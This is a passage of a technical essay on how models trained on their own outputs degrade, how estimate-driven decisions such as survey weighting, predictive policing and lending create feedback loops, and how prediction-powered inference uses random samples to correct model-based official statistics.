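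Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, and the models' error stayed flat or fell as data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so even the benchmark was model output. With images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and later models no longer produced details such as glasses. For regression, later models are guaranteed not to become much worse than the first, but none of them becomes better.

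### Fresh data and verification

To improve, the models need new information. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a process in which every round adds both fresh real data and synthetic data, and nobody can tell the two apart. They prove that the models converge on the truth. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the error after t rounds is at most proportional to

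t^(−min(p, α))

where α is the real share of each new batch and p describes how fast the model would learn from real data alone. For a simple average, p is 0.5. If everything is real, ten times as many rounds cut this limit on the error by 68 percent. If a tenth is real, they cut it by only 21 percent. A small amount of fresh data can therefore prevent collapse, but progress may be very slow.

The fresh data also have to be accurate. Wang and colleagues show that if the data come from a source with a constant bias, the models converge on the biased value. The US rent index recovered because officials went back and collected accurate rents. If Papua New Guinea's bednet teams recorded 20 percent too many people on every visit, their new records would confirm a population estimate that was 20 percent too high.

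*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion for avoiding collapse with normal distributions. In its model, each generation keeps, on average, a fraction λ of the previous generation's error and adds new noise. With λ = 1, the noise from every generation accumulates. With λ = 0.9, only 0.9² = 0.81 of the accumulated error variance carries over to the next generation. If each generation adds the same noise variance, the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times that variance.

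In practice, models also learn from one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these exchanges as a network and examine which models collapse. A long chain of models avoids collapse if it starts from a stable source, such as real data. A model trained only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also has a good source. For example, a poverty map that uses a census-based population map is a short chain with a stable source. If the population map's makers began retraining it only on its own output, with new noise each time, the poverty map would be at risk even if its own survey continued. A stable source can still be inaccurate, since a flawed map that never changes keeps passing on the same flaws.

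Another approach is to check synthetic data before training on them. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analyse a regression model that generates its own labels, while a verifier accepts only those within a distance δ of the true value. If δ is small enough compared with the noise in the labels, the contribution of the model's initial error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Stricter checking is not always better, because it leaves fewer labels to learn from and, if the model's own error is larger than the added noise, tends to keep those the model already predicts well.

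The verifier in this theory has access to the exact error of every label. Engineers can do something similar with computer code by running it to see whether it works. But somebody has to count the villagers to learn whether an estimate of 1,125 is within 50 of the truth, so verifying an estimate in official statistics usually costs as much as the measurement it was meant to replace.

### What carries over to official figures

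The standard models of collapse draw new random samples in every generation. Most official estimates are best guesses with no random part, and repeated training on those has a different effect. Let X be the covariates of all places and ŵ the weights from an ordinary regression. The published estimates are Xŵ. Refitting the same regression to them gives

(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀXŵ = ŵ

The model's weights don't change, so its estimates stay the same and become neither more nor less accurate, however often an office repeats the exercise.

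Refitting a model to its own predictions can make the statistics that describe its fit misleading. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 measured villages, predicts values for 9,000 others with similar covariates, and refits the model to all 10,000, treating the predictions as measurements. The predictions lie exactly on the fitted line, so the weights stay the same. But the average squared residual falls to a tenth and the number of villages rises tenfold, so the reported standard errors shrink to a tenth of their former size, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about any village.

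Some methods cause decay even without noise. Many models are fitted with a penalty, such as the LASSO, that pulls their weights towards zero to avoid overfitting. If the penalty shrinks every weight by 5 percent, ten rounds of refitting to the model's own predictions leave each weight at 60 percent of its original size, and 50 rounds leave it at 8 percent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite work by Mobahi and colleagues, which found that the first rounds can help by reducing overfitting, but that the predictions eventually shrink to zero. Statistics Canada's original crop model would have avoided this problem, because the office re-estimated the weights without the penalty after choosing the covariates.

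Otherwise, decay in official figures needs sampling noise, lost covariates or a changing world.

An office introduces sampling noise when it publishes simulated values, like those small area estimation uses internally to get poverty rates right, instead of best guesses. The noise has little effect when samples are large. Papua New Guinea's population model had 16,903 labels, and by the formula for a normal distribution, ten generations of that size would reduce the expected variance by less than a tenth of one percent. The effective number of labels is smaller because neighbouring areas resemble each other, but it would have to be far smaller to cause a problem. But if an office described incomes in each district from 32 simulated households and repeated this ten times, only 73 percent of the variance within districts would remain on average.

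Lost covariates are probably a more common problem. Suppose a first map uses satellite images and phone data, and a second team without access to the phone data trains a model on that map. The second map loses whatever the phone data added that the images can't reproduce. Squared-error training replaces the lost information with an average, so the predictions shrink further towards the mean than those of the first map. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) gives this averaging as one theoretical explanation for the loss of variance across generations. A third team with the same images can reproduce the second map exactly, so no more is lost until somebody drops another covariate. In Maine the change went the other way, because the new model had more detailed covariates than the layer's classifier.

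Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that covariates can also be lost without anyone deciding to drop them. Analysts with thousands of candidate variables often keep only those most strongly related to the labels. If the labels come from earlier models, that ranking gradually changes and relevant variables drop out. Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. After several generations of estimated labels, they gave the final model real labels again, but it still predicted worse than before because relevant variables had already been removed. Accumulating data can prevent this if the combined labels still rank the relevant variables highest. If the ranking has already reversed, a larger sample makes it more certain that the wrong variables will be selected.

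This could happen in official statistics on crop yields. Suppose Statistics Canada had left spring frost out of the few covariates it chose for its crop model one year, then trained the next year's model on its own estimates. Those estimates would reflect frost only through other covariates, so the selection procedure would be unlikely to add frost back, even after a spring in which it ruined the crop.

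The third cause is a changing world, and its effect has been measured in AI weather models. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined forecasts of land temperatures in the northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025. The forecasts came from two models, FourCastNet, whose training data ended in 2015, and Pangu, whose training data ended in 2017. Although each forecast started from the actual weather of the day, by the ninth day FourCastNet was on average 0.45°C too cold and Pangu 0.07°C. The pattern of forecast temperatures resembled that of 15 to 20 years earlier. The errors were largest on the hottest days, which were rare in the training data. Assuming that the weather would stay the same for nine days gave average temperatures that matched the period being forecast.

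Landsberg and Barnes scored the forecasts against ERA5, which includes the recent warming, so this bias came from training on correct data about a cooler climate, not from faulty labels. Retraining on recent years of ERA5 should therefore help, because observations keep ERA5's temperatures up to date.

Retraining a model on its own recent estimates would not correct drift. In the earlier example, a 2015 survey gave the rule that wealth equals 20 + 4 × light, and cheap solar lamps later changed it to 8 + 4 × light. If a statistical office applies the old rule to satellite images from 2025, its estimates will be dated 2025 but will all lie on the 2015 line. An engineer who trains a new model on them will get 20 + 4 × light again, with an R-squared of 1, and the model will still overestimate the wealth of every village with the new lamps by 12 points.

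## Can decisions based on estimates make the estimates look right?

An estimate can also influence the measurements later used to check it. It may be used to set survey weights or to decide where officials look, or it may lead to building work that changes the covariates of the next model. The effect on surveys is clear in US labour statistics. The evidence that estimates affect where officials look comes mostly from mathematics and simulations of policing. The effect through covariates is inferred from how population maps work.

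### Surveys scaled to an estimated population

Suppose a region has 1.0 million people, but the official estimate is 1.2 million. Interviewers question 1,000 residents and find that 100 of them, or 10 percent, are unemployed. To estimate the total number of unemployed people, the statistical office gives each respondent a weight of 1,200, so that the weights add up to the official population. It then publishes an estimate of 120,000 unemployed people (100 × 1,200), when there are really 100,000. A larger survey would not reveal the mistake. With 10,000 respondents, each weight would be 120, and the weights would still add up to 1.2 million.

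The US Census Bureau estimates the population every year by adjusting the last census for births, deaths and migration. According to its *About Population and Housing Unit Estimates*, the results help to allocate federal money, set the totals for surveys and serve as denominators for birth and death rates. *The Currency of Our Data* (Census Bureau, 2023) counts 353 federal programmes that used the bureau's data, including these estimates, to distribute more than $2.8 trillion in fiscal year 2021.

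The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. The Census Bureau scales the answers to match estimated population totals for combinations of age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. The bureau's *The Use of Population Estimates as Controls to the American Community Survey* explains that such totals reduce random error and correct for groups that a survey covers less well. But they also fix part of the result in advance. Jed Kolko, an economist who formerly oversaw the bureau, wrote in Washington Monthly (2025) that the survey was already due to show 5,308,938 Hispanic men aged 25 to 34 in October 2025.

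New totals arrive each January. The table shows how the previous month's results changed when the new totals were applied to the same survey answers. It draws on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2025* (2025) and *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026).

| Change from the new totals | January 2025 update | January 2026 update |
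|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 and over | +2,871,000 | −231,000 |
| Employed | +2,000,000 | −1,432,000 |
| Unemployed | +105,000 | +15,000 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.1 points | No change |

The 2026 update hardly changed the estimated total population, but it included fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65, so the statistics showed 1.4 million fewer workers. The unemployment rate is much less sensitive to errors in the population totals, because they affect both its numerator and its denominator. The bureau does not revise the official figures for earlier months, so anyone who compares employment before and after January will mistake part of the update for a real change.

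The fixed totals can also make one group appear to grow when members of another stop responding. For example, if a demographic group has an official total of one million and 100 respondents, 60 native-born and 40 immigrants, each respondent stands for 10,000 people. If ten of the immigrants stop answering, the other 90 respondents must still represent a million people, so each now stands for about 11,111. The native-born population then appears to grow from 600,000 to about 667,000.

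Something similar happened between January and November 2025, when the survey showed the native-born population aged 16 and over rising by 3.8 million and the immigrant population falling by 1.86 million. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025) found that the number of native-born respondents had fallen by 6.2 percent, and the number of immigrants without citizenship by 16.6 percent. Using job growth from a separate survey of employers, it estimated that the immigrant population had shrunk by between 123,000 and 627,000. Members of the Trump administration had announced that two million more native-born Americans were working than a year earlier. Kolko calculated that 1.2 million of that increase came from the January update.

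These errors can form a loop only if the survey also influences the totals. *Realizing the Potential of the American Community Survey* (National Research Council, 2015) reports that this larger annual survey supplies the international migration figures that go into its own totals. Kolko describes the chain in *Can new data solve an immigration puzzle?* The bureau scaled the 2023 survey to a population estimate that relied on the 2022 survey, which it had scaled to an estimate that relied on the 2021 survey, and so on. He worried that this would delay recognition of a sudden change in immigration, but did not know how to calculate the delay.

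A rough calculation suggests that the weights alone would not cause a long delay. Say a group has grown from 9 to 10 million because a million immigrants arrived, but its official total is still 9 million. If the survey reaches newcomers as easily as everyone else, they make up 10 percent of respondents, and their weighted count is 900,000. The next population estimate will include most of the increase.

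The error is larger if the survey misses the newcomers. The Census Bureau (2024) found that recent humanitarian migrants, the fastest-growing group, were the least likely to appear in its survey. When it adjusted for them using records such as visas, refugee admissions and releases at the border, its estimate of net migration for the year to June 2023 doubled from 1.14 million to 2.29 million. The bureau could detect the error with these records because they did not depend on the survey. It then scaled the 2024 survey to a total about 5 million higher, according to *Population Controls and Other Methodology for the 2024 ACS 1-Year Estimates*. That survey's immigration figure was so close to the administrative records that the bureau used it without adjustment, though the higher total may explain some of the agreement.

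Emigration is harder to check because people who have left can't answer a survey. The Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) lists a fall in the number of immigrants in the Current Population Survey among the sources that informed its research on emigration. If many of the missing immigrants had only stopped answering, counting them as emigrants would remove them from the official population, and next year's survey would match a total that excluded them. The bureau acknowledges that non-response could explain part of the fall. It does not say how much the survey affected the final estimate, but the adjustment it describes in most detail uses a Mexican survey, which does not depend on the bureau's population estimates.

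A new census gives the estimates a new starting point, which removes much of the accumulated error. In *Quality of the Population Estimates in Danger After 2030* (2026), Jan Vink, a demographer at Cornell, gives the example of New York City, whose estimated population for July 2020 rose from 8.25 to 8.75 million once the bureau incorporated the census. Some of that difference may reflect a more complete count than in 2010. Vink warns that proposed rules for the 2030 census would make it a worse starting point by excluding some residents and dropping the questions on race and ethnicity.

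### Police patrols and recorded crime

A police force that sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime may record more crime there as a result. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

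Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20 percent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those crimes back into the algorithm. Its forecasts concentrated more and more on the places it had already targeted.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain the mechanism with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

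Suppose crime is equally common in districts A and B, but police have 60 crime records from A and 40 from B. A forecast based on these records assigns patrols in the same proportion, and each patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to A and find six crimes, and 40 go to B and find four. The records now total 66 and 44, so A still has 60 percent. The new data match the forecast even though the districts have the same crime rate.

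If the districts differ, the urn exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B, the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100 percent. This can take a very long time, however. Starting from 100 records each, the numbers of records n_A and n_B grow on average so that

n_B/100 = (n_A/100)^1.1

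By this formula, B has 60 percent of the records only after about 130,000 patrols, or more than 350 years at one patrol a day. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more or when the system drops old records. In a simulation with Oakland data, where 1 percent of the records were removed each day, the model ended up sending every patrol to the same one of two districts, even though that district had only 57 percent of the crime.

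The proposed correction discards more of the crimes found in places that police visit often. In the example with equal crime, 60 percent of patrols go to A, so the analyst discards 60 percent of the crimes found there and 40 percent of those found in B. This leaves 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 new records in A and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 in B. With 100 patrols a day, A's average share of the records changes as follows.

| Days | All records kept | With the correction |
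|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 57% |
| 100 | 60% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |

Keeping every record but giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts has the same effect. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to households that were more likely to enter the sample.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they reach the police without a patrol. If these reports get half the weight in the Oakland example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier district 60 percent of patrols, close to the correct 57. This assumes residents of both districts are equally likely to report crime. But in simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, the problem seemed to persist even with many reports. The loop is probably a greater danger for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglaries, which victims report.

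Field evidence is limited. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not use forecasts PredPol had issued, and that few independent tests exist because the companies have not released their raw data. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), the researchers say their argument does not depend on the estimates of drug use, since even representative records would become unrepresentative. That is correct if patrols add to the records, but the researchers assumed the 20 percent increase.

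In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used a randomised trial and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols that followed the algorithm and the control group. Two of the three had helped develop PredPol's method. The trial is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than existing practice, but it does not rule out a slow drift in the records. Human analysts often work from the same police data, so both groups could share a bias.

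### Roads and clinics as covariates

Many population models use distance to roads or other facilities as a covariate, and governments may use population estimates to decide where to build those facilities. Suppose a model estimates a valley's population as

people = 1,500 − 50 × kilometres to the nearest clinic

Suppose two valleys have 1,000 people each, and a model estimates higher populations closer to clinics. It estimates 1,200 people in the valley 6 kilometres from a clinic and 800 in the one 14 kilometres away. The health ministry builds its next clinic in the first valley because more people seem to live there. That valley's distance to a clinic falls to zero, so the next estimate rises to 1,500. The new map appears to confirm that the ministry chose well, even though the valley still has 1,000 people.

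Families might later move to be near the clinic. A census would then find more people in the first valley, and officials could take this as proof that the original estimate was right.

This example is hypothetical. To test for such a loop in a real country, researchers would need successive maps made with the same model, a record of what the government built between them, and counts of people both where it built and where it did not. A modeller can avoid the problem by leaving out covariates that the government changes in response to the estimates, though this may make the map less accurate.

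Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, is a real example of a company changing the data its own model relied on. It consistently overestimated flu from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac write that many people blame a change to Google's search suggestions, which began suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. This was not a complete feedback loop, because the flu estimates had not caused the new suggestions. The error was also discovered, because health authorities were still collecting their own flu data.

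### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In one example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it predicts are risky, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default.

To put numbers on this, suppose the true default rate is 10 percent plus half the rate that the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 10 percent, 15 percent of borrowers default. It retrains its model and predicts 15 percent, and 17.5 percent default. The predictions keep rising until they reach 20 percent, where the predicted and actual rates agree and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In symbols, its parameters θ_PS satisfy

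θ_PS = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Here ℓ is a model's error on a case Z, and D(θ_PS) is the distribution of cases that arises when people act on the stable model, θ_PS. Of all models, the stable one best fits the cases that its own use has helped to produce.

A test on new borrowers would confirm the 20 percent default rate that the bank's model predicts. But half of those defaults happen only because the bank raised its interest rates in response to the prediction.

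A stable model is not always the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 60 percent plus a fifth of the forecast. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. A forecast of 83 percent is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time, but it has a smaller average squared error because it makes the coin more predictable.

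Retraining reaches a stable point if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the error function is well behaved. Otherwise it may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining leads to the worst model available. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, notes that the result can also depend on where retraining starts.

The bank finds out who defaults, but a police force or statistical office may see only records that its own decisions have influenced. Its model can therefore be stable and still wrong about the world. The urn with 60 percent of its records from district A is an example, because the new records keep matching a false forecast. Patrols might also deter crime, which could make a correct forecast look wrong.

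### When people contest a figure

Feedback can correct an estimate when an error costs somebody money. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2021) describes a Census Bureau programme that lets local governments challenge their population estimates. After the September 2001 attacks made the census data for part of Manhattan obsolete, New York City used the programme to submit its own estimate based on housing units. The National Research Council credits this with helping to keep the survey totals sound.

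A local government needs staff and good records to make such a challenge, and it has little reason to object if the estimate is too high. Suppose two towns have 1,000 people each, but the official estimates are 900 and 1,100. If only the first town challenges its estimate and wins, its figure becomes correct, but the combined total rises from a correct 2,000 to 2,100.

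## How much measurement is needed to keep estimates correct?

Challenges from local governments correct only the figures that somebody has a reason to dispute. A random sample of measurements reveals errors whether the estimates are too high or too low, and the sample can be fairly small if the model is good. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) explains how to combine the sample with the model's estimates.

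### Correcting an average

Suppose a government wants to know the average wealth score of 100,000 households. A model predicts a score for each, and the predictions average 30. Interviewers then visit 1,000 households picked at random and find an average of 27. The model had predicted an average of 31 for those same households, so its predictions are about 4 points too high on average. The corrected estimate is 30 − 4 = 26.

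In symbols, with N predictions f(x) and n measured values y,

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x) + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x))

The first sum covers everyone and the second covers only the measured sample. Any constant error in the model appears in both sums with opposite signs and cancels. More generally, the estimate is right on average however bad the model is.

The result is 26, while the survey alone gives 27. The model predicted 31 for the sampled households but 30 for households in general, so the sample probably contains slightly too many well-off families. The method adjusts for this bad luck, which makes it more precise than the survey alone. Its variance is approximately

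Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

whereas the variance of the survey average is Var(y)/n. Say the true scores have a variance of 1 and a calibrated model has an R-squared of 0.6. The predictions then have a variance of 0.6 and the errors 0.4. With 1,000 measured people and 100,000 predictions, the variance is

0.6/100,000 + 0.4/1,000 = 0.000406

A survey without a model would need 1/0.000406, or about 2,460 people, to be as precise.

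Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used this formula as the "difference estimator". They extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and allowed the predictions to come from any machine-learning model. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared their method with an earlier correction and found that only theirs gave valid confidence intervals without very strong assumptions.

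The formula assumes the model was not trained on the measured sample. If it was, its errors would be smaller there than elsewhere. An office could train on half the sample and correct with the other half, but this wastes data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead trains several models, each on a different part of the sample, and checks each one on the households left out of its training. In the paper's tests, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than splitting the sample in half.

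### Poor models and missing samples

The gain depends heavily on R-squared. The table assumes a calibrated model and 100,000 predictions.

| R-squared | A sample of 1,000 is as precise as a survey of | Sample needed to match a survey of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,110 | 901 |
| 0.3 | 1,422 | 702 |
| 0.6 | 2,463 | 402 |
| 0.9 | 9,174 | 101 |

A badly scaled model can make the basic formula worse than the survey alone. If predictions vary as much as the true scores but are unrelated to them, the variance of y − f is 2, and 1,000 interviews are worth only about 500. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ on the predictions:

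estimate = survey average + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it is the ordinary survey average. The value that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

λ is zero for the unrelated predictions, so a useless model does no harm. But the office has to estimate λ from its sample, so this protection is reliable only when the sample is reasonably large.

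Calculating the second term of the original formula requires a measured sample. Without one, the model's bias stays in the estimate. Adding more predictions narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centered on a biased value.

### Why the sample must be random and current

The correction works only if the model's average error in the sample is the same, apart from chance, as in the population. A random sample from today's population ensures this. Say a model's estimates are 2 points too high in villages near roads and 10 points too high in remote villages, and half of all villages are remote. The average error is 6 points. If interviewers visit only villages near roads, they will find an error of 2 points, and the corrected estimate will still be 4 points too high.

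An old sample has a similar problem. In the solar lamp example, a correction based on the 2015 survey would be zero, even though the predictions for 2025 were 12 points too high.

A model trained on older data can still reduce the number of people who must be measured. To study how income affects private health insurance in California, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a model trained on the previous year's census data and corrected its estimates with a random sample from 2019. They needed to measure 5,569 people to establish that the effect exceeded a set threshold, compared with 6,653 without the model.

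They also offer versions for samples that differ from the population, but these need further assumptions. For example, they used labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014, which assumes that plankton and debris look the same in both years and only their proportions change. The result agreed with a hand count. Solar lamps would break this kind of assumption, because they make a village look brighter than it used to at the same level of wealth.

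People can have different chances of being selected, as long as the office knows those chances and weights the sample accordingly. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, notes that the correction is then unbiased even if the model makes similar errors in neighbouring places. Without known probabilities, an adjustment can get the average right and still leave a regression coefficient wrong. The standard error doesn't reveal this mistake, because it measures how much estimates vary between samples, and the same mistake can affect the estimate from every sample.

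In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how much convenient samples distort estimates of a crop map's accuracy. They used five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel to claim subsidies, so the map's true accuracy is known. They simulated six ways that field teams choose parcels, such as skipping small ones or working only in a pilot region, and drew 1,000 labels each time. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, giving both crop classes equal weight. When the simulated teams favoured large parcels in one Slovenian region, the usual test overstated the score by 0.20. Working near roads made almost no difference in any region. A convenient sample can therefore give a sound estimate, but an office has no good way to check whether it does without a random sample.

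The researchers then tried to correct the samples by weighting the labels. They used a second model to estimate how likely each kind of parcel was to be labelled, and gave more weight to labels from the less likely kinds. For the worst habit in each region, the largest average error was 0.07 with this method, compared with 0.18 with a test that kept training and test labels in separate 5-kilometre blocks. But the 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 89 percent of the time.

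Reweighting also leaves few useful labels. With weights w, a sample is worth about

(Σw)² / Σw²

equally weighted labels. In a Kenyan dataset from cameras on the helmets of people travelling by road, 2,478 labels were worth only 20. The estimated score for a map of cropland fell from 0.93 to 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. Trees cover 44 percent of the region, but the roadside labels seldom include them. If the teams had never labelled a wooded area, no weight could have made up for it.

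### Results from maps and surveys

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on deforestation in the Amazon, using 1,596 parcels of land with reliable labels. To show that some forest had disappeared between 2000 and 2015, they needed 21 labelled parcels with a satellite map and 35 without it. Treating the map as a measurement gave a narrow interval that missed the true share of lost forest.

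For regressions on satellite maps, Lu and colleagues correct the coefficient directly:

corrected coefficient = map coefficient, all places + (true coefficient − map coefficient, sampled places)

The true coefficient in the brackets comes from running the regression on the measured values. The same principle can repair policy effects that shrinkage has weakened. The correction was tested on four regressions, with 500 to 1,386 measured places and 46,418 to 983,238 mapped ones. Depending on the coefficient, it made estimates as precise as those from a measured sample 1.2 to 16.7 times as large. It also changed a conclusion about the Amazon, where deforestation was clearly less likely further from rivers according to the map alone, but the corrected interval included no association.

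In simulations by Lu and colleagues, random noise reduced the gain more than a regular distortion did. With heavy noise in both population and forest cover, the sample was worth only 1.3 times its size for the population coefficient. With maps that compressed high values, it was worth 7 times its size, because a map that is wrong in a predictable way still contains a lot of information. They recommend that map makers publish a random sample of measurements kept out of training and explain how they drew it.

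The gains are smaller when a model predicts people's answers to survey questions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, studied 46 health questions from one large US survey and 37 opinion questions from another. They used characteristics such as age, education and occupation to predict answers for both the respondents and more than three million people in a census survey that didn't ask these questions.

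| Average gain in effective sample size | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on earlier years of the survey | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Model trained on the same year's answers | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

These figures are for national averages, and gains for regression coefficients were mostly smaller. By the formula above, a gain of 12 percent corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.11, so the models left most of the variation in answers unexplained. For some questions the gain was much larger, at roughly 35 percent for self-rated health. The best language models in the test were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Newer ones may do better, but there is a limit, because a person's age, education and job don't determine their opinions.

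Language models were more useful for questions without earlier data. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about the same as predictions from a model trained on 1,000 interviews. But using a language model without correction was risky. Its average for one health question differed from the survey average by 1.37 standard deviations.

Wei and Zhu also treated the whole health survey as a population and repeatedly sampled a tenth of it. The largest bias was 0.006 standard deviations for the corrected estimates and 0.049 for predictions alone. When they ignored the survey's sampling weights, the largest bias of the corrected estimates rose to 0.104, which was worse than with no correction.

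### Choosing where to measure

An office can get more from the same number of visits by sending interviewers where the model is least certain. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each unit a selection probability π and use

estimate = (1/N) Σ [f(x) + s × (y − f(x))/π]

where s is 1 for units that interviewers visit and 0 for the rest. A village with a one-in-ten chance of a visit thus stands for ten villages like it. The best choice is to make π proportional to the size of the error expected in each place.

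A statistics office might have 10,000 villages to cover and enough money for 1,000 visits. In this example, the model's typical error is 5 points in 9,000 ordinary villages and 30 points in 1,000 mining villages. The best plan is to visit each ordinary village with probability 0.067 and each mining village with probability 0.4, or about 600 and 400 visits. The correction to the model's estimate is then as precise as one from 2,000 visits to villages chosen with equal probability.

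Each village's probability of being visited has to be known and above zero. If officials picked the villages that looked most uncertain and averaged their errors, they would apply the mining villages' errors to every village. They would also never detect an error in ordinary villages if those villages had no chance of a visit.

The model's uncertainty estimates may also be wrong. Suppose the office believes the typical error in mining villages is only 1 point. It will then visit about 22 of them and give each a weight of 46, so a few large errors will dominate the result. The office can limit the damage by mixing the targeted plan with one that gives every village an equal chance of being visited.

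| Plan for 1,000 visits | Worth in purely random visits if uncertainty is judged correctly | Worth if the office misjudges the mining villages |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every village | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fully targeted | 2,000 | 259 |
| Average of the two probabilities | 1,786 | 664 |

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) found this problem in polling data on a presidential candidate's approval. A model trained on few people gave poor estimates of its own uncertainty, and targeted sampling did worse than giving everyone an equal chance of selection. The paper's method combines targeted and uniform sampling. It sets the mix by estimating how large the errors are and allowing for mistakes in that estimate. On the polling data, it did better than either kind of sampling alone. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) selects units one at a time and can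 update the model after each answer, but it also includes some uniform sampling so that every remaining unit can be chosen.

Good uncertainty scores can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. Zrnic and Candès report that some of their experiments needed over 80 percent fewer measurements than an ordinary survey. But a measurement plan that is best for estimating the national average may be poor for another purpose, such as comparing regions, so an office has to decide in advance what it most needs to know.

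### What the correction can't do

A national sample corrects the national average. If a model is 10 points too high in the north and 10 points too low in the south, the average error is zero, so the correction leaves both regional estimates wrong. To correct both, the office needs a random sample in each region, which becomes expensive when there are many. Malawi has 420 small areas. If the model's R-squared is 0.6 in each, matching the precision of 1,000 interviews per area would take about 400 per area, or 168,000 in total. Small area estimation can work with a few dozen households per area, but only by also using data from other areas.

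Estimates for rare groups need large samples for the same reason. A random sample of 1,000 people contains about ten from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. Even if the model has an R-squared of 0.6 for that group, the standard error of the group's correction is √(0.4/10) = 0.2 standard deviations. Wei and Zhu warn that good overall accuracy can hide poor predictions for a small group, and that confidence intervals from very small samples are unreliable. A statistical office can sample more of the group if it has a list of members, but there may be no list for groups such as recent migrants.

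The measured values also contain errors, and the method treats them as the truth. If a new questionnaire raises reported consumption by 12 percent, as India's did in the countryside, the correction will raise the model's estimates to match. Random mistakes in the answers are less serious because they only make the result less precise. Non-response is more serious because the model's errors may differ for people who don't answer. Likewise, human checks of an LLM judge's grades won't correct mistakes that the human graders share.

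### How far can a survey shrink?

If a model has an R-squared of 0.6, an office could cut a survey from 1,000 people to about 400 and still estimate the average with the same precision. But the R-squared usually comes from past data. If the relationship has changed and the R-squared is now 0.3, the 400 interviews give only as much precision as about 570 would without the model. The interval calculated from the new sample will be wider to reflect this, as long as the sample is large enough to estimate the size of the model's errors.

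The office also needs to know how large a bias the smaller survey could still detect. Sanford and colleagues suggest calculating this "minimum detectable bias" before collecting data. For an average, and with the usual 80 percent chance of detection at the 5 percent significance level, it is about

2.8 × √((1 − R²)/n)

standard deviations. On a wealth scale with a standard deviation of 19 points and an R-squared of 0.6, this gives

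| Villages measured at random | Smallest average bias likely to be detected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points |
| 25 | 6.7 points |

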